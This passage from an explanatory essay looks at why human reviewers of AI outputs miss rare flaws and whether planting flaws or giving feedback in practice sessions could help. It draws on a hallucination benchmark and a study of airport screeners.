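The reviewer now gets more verdicts right and wastes less of other people's time, but misses 65 flaws instead of 35. Approving everything would get even more verdicts right, at 99%. Judging reviewers by how often they are right would therefore encourage them to miss flaws. Whether the reviewer is now doing a better job depends on how much harm the errors do. Missing thirty more flaws might not matter in advertising copy, but could matter a great deal in software that controls medical equipment.

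Some AI outputs have higher error rates. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* found hallucinations in 31.4% of the exchanges in its benchmark, and in 60.0% of those about maths and number problems. Reviewers of outputs like these would encounter enough flaws to stay alert. As systems improve, the low-prevalence effect becomes a bigger concern, and the remaining flaws may also be harder to see.

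Planted flaws could help here too by making flaws more common. If a team planted flaws in 400 of the 9,900 sound outputs, 5% of all outputs would be flawed instead of 1%, and reviewers would get feedback on the planted ones. The team would have to remove every planted flaw before anyone used the outputs, and reviewers would still need to be able to recognise the natural flaws.

Short practice sessions avoid the risk of leaving a planted flaw behind. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new screeners at the end of their training. The screeners first searched simulated bags in which threats were rare, with no feedback. In the next session, half the bags contained a threat, and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. When threats became rare again, the screeners caught more of them than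 in the first session and were more willing to report one. All the screeners did the sessions in the same order, so general practice may explain part of the improvement. The final test also came straight after the practice session, so it doesn't show how often screeners would need to repeat the practice.
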